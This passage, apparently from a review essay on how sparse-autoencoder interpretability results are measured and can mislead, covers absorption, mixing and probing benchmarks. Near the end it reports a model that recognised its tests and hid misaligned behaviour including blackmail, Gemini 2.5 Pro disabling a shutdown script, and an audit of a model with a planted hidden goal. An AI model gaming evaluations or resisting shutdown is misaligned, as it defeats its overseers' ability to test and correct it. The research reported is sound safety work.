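The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the values add up to $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty shrinks as absorption grows. With full absorption, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". In the researchers' artificial data, the general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5% of the time, so full absorption lowers the average total from $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ to 0.25. If every direction must have length one, the total still falls, but only to 0.27. An SAE trained on this data learned the absorbed solution without being designed to.

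To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues took the words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. Their absorption rate is the share of these words on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive and a single other latent clearly takes their place. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases in which several latents replace the main ones or a main latent is still weakly active.

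Absorption rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the papers count absorption differently. *SAEBench* extends the measure to partial and shared absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two rates: a mean rate that includes partial absorption, and a stricter rate for full absorption. Absorption counts as full only if one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe.

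*HiPACE* uses the word for something else, namely a single latent that replaces a whole family of related concepts. Suppose $k$ of these concepts are present, each made up of a shared direction and a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, using $k$ separate latents costs $\lambda k$, while using only the shared one costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

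$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Absorption makes an SAE look sparser without worsening its reconstruction, and legibility tests seldom reveal it. The strongest activations of the "starts with S" latent all fit its label, even though the latent fails to activate on "short". A detection test exposes this failure only if it includes a passage that contains "short" but no other word that activates the latent, and few random passages do. To identify absorption, researchers can look for words that a probe classifies correctly but the latent misses, and that have latents of their own.

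In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reduce this problem but reconstruct activations slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

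### Better reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

Allowing more active latents raises variance explained but can make each latent less reliable. In the largest dictionary that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-2, raising the number of active latents, $K$, from 32 to 128 cut the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89. Over the same range, the rarer latents disappeared more often after a paraphrase. A near-tie between the last latent the SAE keeps and the first it drops is a warning sign. The share of texts where the two were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% to 54%.

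Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, can raise variance explained even when no one can describe them. Suppose 20 of a dictionary's 50,000 live latents are active on most tokens, have no clear meaning, and supply 15 of the 80 percentage points of variance explained. They add at most 20 to L0. If legibility is scored on a random sample of 200 latents, the sample would contain 0.08 of them on average, so they would almost certainly not affect the score. A histogram of how often each latent is active would reveal them. The researcher can then hold them at their average values and measure the variance explained again.

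*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE allowed too few active latents mixes features that tend to occur together, and that the mixed dictionary reconstructs activations better than the correct one.

For example, suppose an SAE can activate only one latent per token, and the features for French and legal language have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Most tokens have neither feature. Of the rest, half have both, a quarter are only French and a quarter are only legal. With the correct directions, the SAE reconstructs tokens with one feature perfectly but misses one of the features on tokens with both, so its average squared error on tokens with at least one feature is 0.50. With the tilted directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, neither latent represents a single concept, but the error is 0.36 on tokens with one feature and 0.04 on tokens with both, for an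 average of 0.20.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made from the true features. A plot of sparsity against reconstruction would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one. They prove that when L0 is too low, gradual training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

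The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents can reveal mixing, since latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. With artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at about 200. Finding the right L0 this way requires training SAEs at several L0 values. In the artificial data, it was safer to start with a high L0 and reduce it during training, because an SAE that started too low never fully recovered.

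Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, since many public ones are below 100. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that mixing can improve reconstruction. For one layer of Gemma, a wide range of L0 values gave almost equally low similarity, and they trust their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. In the earlier work on first letters, the latents with the best F1 came from SAEs with an L0 of 25–100, depending on the layer, although Chanin and colleagues warned against treating that as an optimum. The best L0 may well differ between concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

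### Descriptions that pass easy tests

Vague descriptions score well when the inactive passages in a test are random. Suppose a latent responds to error handling in Python and the explainer describes it as "computer code". Using this description, the judge predicts that the latent is active in 95 of 100 active passages and, because few random web pages contain code, in only 2 of 100 random ones. Its accuracy is $(95 + 98)/200 = 96.5\%$. If the inactive passages are instead ones that activate other latents for code, the judge predicts activity in about 95 of those too, and its accuracy falls to about 50%. A drop this large shows that the description is too broad, and papers should report the score from the harder test.

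A unit with several meanings can seem to have only one if researchers look only at its strongest activations in a single collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

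The researchers explain this partly by geometry. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences along almost any direction therefore tend to lie close together and have something in common. This fits their finding that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion because they are zero on most text, but some tests still make it likely. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol in which GPT-4 writes a description from five of the 20 text fragments with the highest activations. The score comes from five other strong fragments and five random ones, all from one collection of web text. The protocol gives GPT-4 no fragments with weak activations, and the strong ones dominate the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend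 testing on several datasets. If a description's score falls sharply on a new dataset, the description probably reflects the first dataset more than the unit.

### Steering results chosen afterwards

Choosing the best strength separately for each latent gives a latent with a wrong label many chances to pass. Suppose 10% of such latents pass by accident at each strength. If the results at 14 strengths were independent, $1 - 0.9^{14} \approx 77\%$ of them would pass at one strength or more. Results at neighbouring strengths are related, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 10%. AxBench, which tried 14 strengths, avoided this problem by choosing the strength on one set of instructions and scoring the result on another. A large gap between the scores on the two sets is a sign of overfitting.

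A lenient judge may find the concept named by a latent's label in almost any steered answer, particularly if the concept is broad. Researchers can check for this by swapping the labels between latents. If 40% of latents pass with their own labels and 30% pass with another latent's, most of the passes are weak evidence that the labels are accurate. A stricter test hides the label and asks the judge which of several concepts the answer was steered towards.

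Showcase examples can be impressive even when steering rarely works. If 1% of latents give striking results, a researcher who tries 1,000 will find about ten, enough for a persuasive page of examples. Researchers can fix this by reporting how many latents they tried and the results for a random sample of them.

### Choosing what to report

With many metrics available, almost any design can rank first on at least one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares four similar Matryoshka variants, and the rankings from different metrics barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. On several metrics, each of the three training seeds produced a different top variant.

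If ten metrics ranked four equally good designs independently, each design would have a $1 - 0.75^{10} = 94\%$ chance of coming first on at least one. Readers should therefore be suspicious if a paper uses a standard suite but omits some of its metrics, or uses an unusual setting without giving a reason. Researchers can fix this by reporting every metric and setting they ran, then confirming any win with new seeds.

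Tuning a metric to match existing benchmarks can also make their agreement look more impressive than it is. *CE-Bench* (2025) combines two scores and a penalty for the number of active latents into a single interpretability score. The researchers chose the penalty size that gave the best agreement with existing benchmark results. They disclosed this, and it is a reasonable way to build a substitute that takes less compute. But agreement on the SAEs used in the search isn't independent evidence that the score is valid. That would require agreement on other SAEs.

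*HiPACE* shows how to change a measure openly. After the preregistered test failed, the researchers developed a new measure on 50 families of related words, settled every detail, and then applied it to families they hadn't used. In two layers, the correlations were −0.68 and −0.93 for the original families and −0.61 and −0.91 for the new ones. The original prediction still failed, but the small drop suggests that the new measure didn't just fit the original families.

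### One dictionary, two reports

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 70,000 are live. The model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the dictionary's reconstructions and 3.2 when only the legible latents vary and the others stay at their averages. It is 12.0 with zero ablation and 5.0 with mean ablation. One report makes every favourable choice, and the other makes none:

| | Favourable choices | Strict choices |
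|---|---|---|
| Legibility test | Strong activations against random passages | All activations against passages from similar latents |
| Live latents that pass | 90% | 45% |
| Legible latents | 63,000 | 31,500 |
| Loss recovered | 98%, whole dictionary, zero ablation | 60%, legible latents only, mean ablation |
| Latents in the steering result | The ten best | A random sample of legible latents |
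| Steering strength | Best for each latent on the reported prompts | Chosen on separate prompts |
| Steering success | 10 out of 10 | 24%, or 5% with swapped labels |

The first headline is "63,000 interpretable features recover 98% of the model's performance and control its behaviour". Correcting the 24% for accidental passes, as with dictionary A, leaves $(0.24 - 0.05)/0.95 = 20\%$ of the legible latents, so the second headline is "About 6,300 latents, or 6% of the dictionary, have labels that predict both their activity and their effects". If splitting gives each concept 1.5 latents on average, these represent about 4,200 concepts.

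Every number in the first report is accurate, but it counts ten times as many features as the second. The second report's harder legibility test accounts for a factor of two, and its requirement that features have a causal effect accounts for the other factor of five. A paper that claimed only legibility wouldn't need to meet that requirement. But the first report's headline says that its 63,000 features control the model's behaviour, and the evidence for that is ten chosen examples.

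### Training on a legibility score

Researchers might try to solve the legibility problem by training an SAE to get a high autointerp score. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the share of the judge's predictions that were correct as their score. Gradient descent can't optimize this score directly, because the number of correct predictions changes in jumps. Researchers could instead optimize a smooth approximation, or train many SAEs and keep the one with the best score.

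The score can rise because better descriptions improve the judge's predictions, or because the latent's activity changes to match what a judge would expect. Suppose a latent tracks a property of the model that is hard to describe. Training could make it respond instead to a simpler property that is easy to name, and the score would rise even though the dictionary no longer captured the original property.

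At the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for each token in the vocabulary, active whenever that token occurs. Its legibility score would be almost perfect and its L0 would be 1, but it would only record which tokens were in the input and explain none of the variation that depends on context. Single-token latents score highly in models with random weights, which suggests that training on the score would favor this kind of dictionary. Training might also produce latents that suit one particular judge but get lower scores from people or a different language model.

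Training on a measure of quality can still be reasonable if researchers also check the result in other ways. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to keep the same latents active after a paraphrase and then measured recall under paraphrase, so their test was close to their training objective. But they used new texts for the final test and checked that reconstruction and the share of live latents stayed close to their previous levels. For a legibility score, the equivalent would be to use a judge that played no part in training, have people rate a sample, and measure how much variance the legible latents explain.

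### Measures that pull against each other

A score is harder to inflate when the cheap ways of raising it lower another score in the same report. Several pairs have this property:

| Score | Cheap way to raise it | Score that usually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Make the latent respond only to typical cases | Recall |
| Recall | Make the latent active more often | Precision |
| Legibility | Use latents for single tokens | Variance explained by the legible latents |
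| Steering towards a concept | Increase the strength | Fluency |
| Cause score on RAVEL | Swap more latents | Isolation score |

The most common pair of metrics, reconstruction and L0, offers less protection against misleading gains. It can reveal that an SAE reconstructs well only because many latents are active. But absorption improves sparsity without worsening reconstruction, and mixing improves reconstruction at the same L0, so both would look like progress on a plot of reconstruction against L0. Measuring precision and recall for some labelled concepts helps, because absorption lowers recall and mixing tends to lower precision.

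Averaging opposed scores removes much of the protection they offer, and *SAEBench* recommends against a single score partly because any choice of weights could hide such trade-offs. Requiring the same latents to pass both a legibility test and a causal test avoids this problem. The single-token dictionary would then need tokens that steer the model. Even a good pair of tests becomes less informative once both scores guide training or tuning, so a researcher should hold back at least one test until the dictionary is final.

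## Whether high scores predict practical use

Practical tasks are good held-out tests because nobody trains standard SAEs on them and researchers can score them without agreeing on what a feature is. If the three criteria measure something real, dictionaries that meet them should help people find a dangerous request, a mislabelled example or a hidden goal. In comparisons on such tasks, simpler methods have usually detected known concepts better than SAEs have. SAEs look more promising for discovering unknown concepts, but there is less evidence for this.

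### Probing 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a probe works better on SAE latents than on the original activations. Each of their 113 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took the last token's activation from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probe was a sparse probe, as in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the activation itself, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

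The researchers expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents can pick up fewer accidental patterns in a small training set than one with thousands of inputs. They therefore varied the number of training examples from two to 1,024, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested some probes on texts unlike the training data.

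To avoid favouring SAEs by luck, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether she would do better with SAE probes among her options. Having the extra option can make her results worse. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.93 on the validation data and 0.92 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. She would pick the SAE probe and get a test AUC of 0.90 instead of 0.92.

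With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score would have fallen slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful improvement, however scarce or unbalanced the data were. Noisy labels made the validation data unreliable too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it had no advantage.

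On eight datasets with altered test texts, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the dictionary had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". This latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It would probably have scored excellently on a legibility test that used English text. Dropping the latents that a language model ranked least relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the change of text had lowered it.

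Progress on the usual SAE metrics brought little improvement in probing. The study compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers were working hard to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among the public SAEs for Gemma, a higher L0 improved probing, while dictionary size had little effect.

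### A result that depended on the baseline

An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes did slightly better than a baseline on one dataset. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. The baseline also used the highest value of each entry in the activation, which works poorly because individual entries have no particular meaning.

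Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its output is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

Training adjusts two vectors. One, $v$, is the direction for the concept, and the other, $q$, sets how much weight each token gets. The probe can therefore find a concept anywhere in the text, as the SAE probe could. On a random subset of the datasets, the share on which the SAE probe won depended heavily on what it was up against:

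| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest values in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever is better on validation data | Whichever is better on validation data | 8.7% |

Someone who stopped at the second row would have credited SAEs with a gain that came largely from reading more of the text.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to SAEs. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, objects to using the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and many at another. The wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than a probe that can use the whole activation.

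Kantamneni and colleagues themselves point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. If so, their results are weak evidence about whether SAEs find the right features, though they still strongly support the conclusion that current SAEs add little to probing.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more demanding test on one task that matters for safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

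A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted test set. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe that could use the full activations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

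Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost some information useful for the task. The team also trained a linear probe on these reconstructions, and its AUC was lower than that of the probe on the original activations by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the shifted set. Testing only on familiar data would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss.

Legibility did not predict practical use any better. Resetting some of the latents before chat training seemed to lower the autointerp score even though probing improved. Smith and colleagues suggest that the reset latents may have had too little training to be legible.

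The researchers could not tell why the SAEs did badly. The SAEs may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for them to learn. In the latter case, an SAE could represent the model correctly and still be unsuited to the task.

The team gave SAE research lower priority afterwards, partly because of this experiment and partly because others had reported poor results on unlearning and, in AxBench, on steering. SAEs have done better than other methods in a few comparisons. Smith and colleagues cite one in which SAEs handled regular expressions (patterns that programmers use to search text) better than the baselines, but they consider such settings rather niche. The team's later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), mentions another in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, except on English-only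 data.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Detecting harmful requests is a poor test of an SAE's main advantage, which is that it needs no labels. Researchers can collect examples and train a probe only if they know what they are looking for, but they can read through an SAE's latents without knowing. A commenter on the same forum post accepts that the probing results matter little to anyone who only wants to discover features, but had hoped that SAEs would be more broadly useful.

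This is a good reply to most of the results on the 113 datasets and on harmful requests, and to much of AxBench, because the researchers named every concept in advance. It doesn't answer the living room result, because someone exploring the dictionary would read the label "mentions of living rooms" and wrongly expect the latent to work in French. It also doesn't help when a simpler method leads to the same discovery.

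Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such cases. In one dataset, where the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, a single latent achieved an AUC of 0.82. But the latent responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It too was most active on punctuation, so it could have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

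In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE latent for bad grammar did not match many of the labels. Judging by a majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also flagged sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples, perhaps because the SAE was trained without the faulty labels.

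In both cases, the researchers made the discovery with an SAE and only later showed that they could have made it with a baseline. Finding it with the baseline was easier because they already knew what to look for. An SAE also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their dataset. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful ones. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They are not sure they would have noticed the flaw without the SAE. A fair comparison would give two groups the same flawed dataset and the same amount of time, and let only one of them use an SAE.

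### Auditing a model for a hidden goal

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic came closer to that design. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the goal to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

SAEs were among the tools that worked, but it isn't possible to tell from the exercise how much they contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small fraction of this data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions were effectively elaborate searches for them. Ordinary semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was also a good baseline. If a real model acquired a bad goal without such documents, semantic search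 would have much less to find, but it is unclear whether SAEs would succeed either.

Similarly, researchers had earlier used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, but deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Both SAE results are still correct, but they are weaker evidence that anyone needs an SAE.

Researchers studying why models hallucinate found, without looking for them, latents that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a person or place. Steering with these latents made the model give made-up facts about unfamiliar names, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. This is good evidence that the latents affect the model's answers, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether another method would have found them.

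### A model that recognised its tests

The clearest use of interpretability in assessing a commercial model before release didn't rely on an SAE. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to roughly 8%.

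Without the tool, the result was 0%, which would have been badly misleading. But the vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The case is therefore strong evidence that working with a model's internals can be useful, but it is no evidence that a dictionary has to meet the three criteria first. A very incomplete understanding was enough here, although an older forum post, *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had argued that the field was probably far from being useful because it explained so little of models' performance.

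The 8% figure is less certain than the finding that 0% was too low. If the vector itself contains some misaligned concepts, adding or subtracting it could create the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this unlikely here, but reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which vector the researchers choose.

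Sometimes a baseline that doesn't use the interpretability tool is enough to solve the problem. A team at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

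### The pragmatic view

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team draws on cases like these to argue that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, someone who wants to find hidden goals in future models could practise on models with planted goals. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher of progress towards the larger goal. The team also recommends trying prompting, simple probes and reading the model's reasoning first, and developing something more complicated only if they fail.

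The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and now considers this a tactical mistake. Nobody knew what reducing the error would let them do, though perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful. The essay also ranks the causal criterion below a practical result, with "this latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of tests" counted as worse evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

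Proxy tasks can include tests of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour or what effect an intervention will have. But scores on these tasks can mislead in the same way as any other score. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every subtle deception.

On this view, a method fails if a simpler one does the task just as well, and an exploratory project fails if it ends without a proxy task that confirms its findings. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and recommends at most one extension, also with a deadline.

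The deadlines are the most controversial part. One commenter on the essay argues that nobody could have justified the most important scientific breakthroughs in advance by their expected uses, and asks how Newton or Darwin would have fared. Others reply that most progress is incremental. The essay accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but says that too many already do.

### The ambitious view

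In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, gives two reasons why the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. Such understanding can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. It is also more likely to remain useful when future models differ from today's, or at least to show that a method is about to stop working.

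On the pragmatic view, the harmful-request probe's AUC of 0.999 is a success and could lead to a safety monitor that needs little compute. Gao's argument implies that a high score isn't enough. Nobody knows which concepts the probe combines, so we can't predict which new kind of request would make it fail.

Gao wants researchers to test written explanations by running the model on values predicted from them, as his team did with GPT-2 small, and to count the explanations as good only if the model still performs well. For circuits, he favours causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right. These are much stricter versions of the legibility and causal criteria. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker ones and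 gradually make them harder.

Gao's main example of progress is a comparison between circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues trained models in which most connections are zero, and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a harsher ablation, with averages taken over all the training text instead of over similar sentences. OpenAI's *Understanding Neural Networks Through Sparse Circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet", and the results so far are for simple behaviours. The comparison also somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because these models were built to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model.

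An interpretability finding may become useful later. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* credits the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns it has already seen, with leading to better designs for a different kind of language model. That is a real benefit, though we can't know whether those designs would have appeared anyway.

A critic of Gao's essay doubts that complete understanding is possible, because models absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. If the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the critic finds it hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic goal.

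Gao would accept that a particular explanation had failed if the model got worse when researchers relied on it. He is less clear about what would show that the whole programme had failed. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but sets no date by which the strictest scores should rise above zero. One of his milestones, a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, could serve as a test if he or others committed to a deadline. Without a deadline, a lack of practical uses doesn't count against the ambitious view, though it would be a reason to stop under the pragmatic view.
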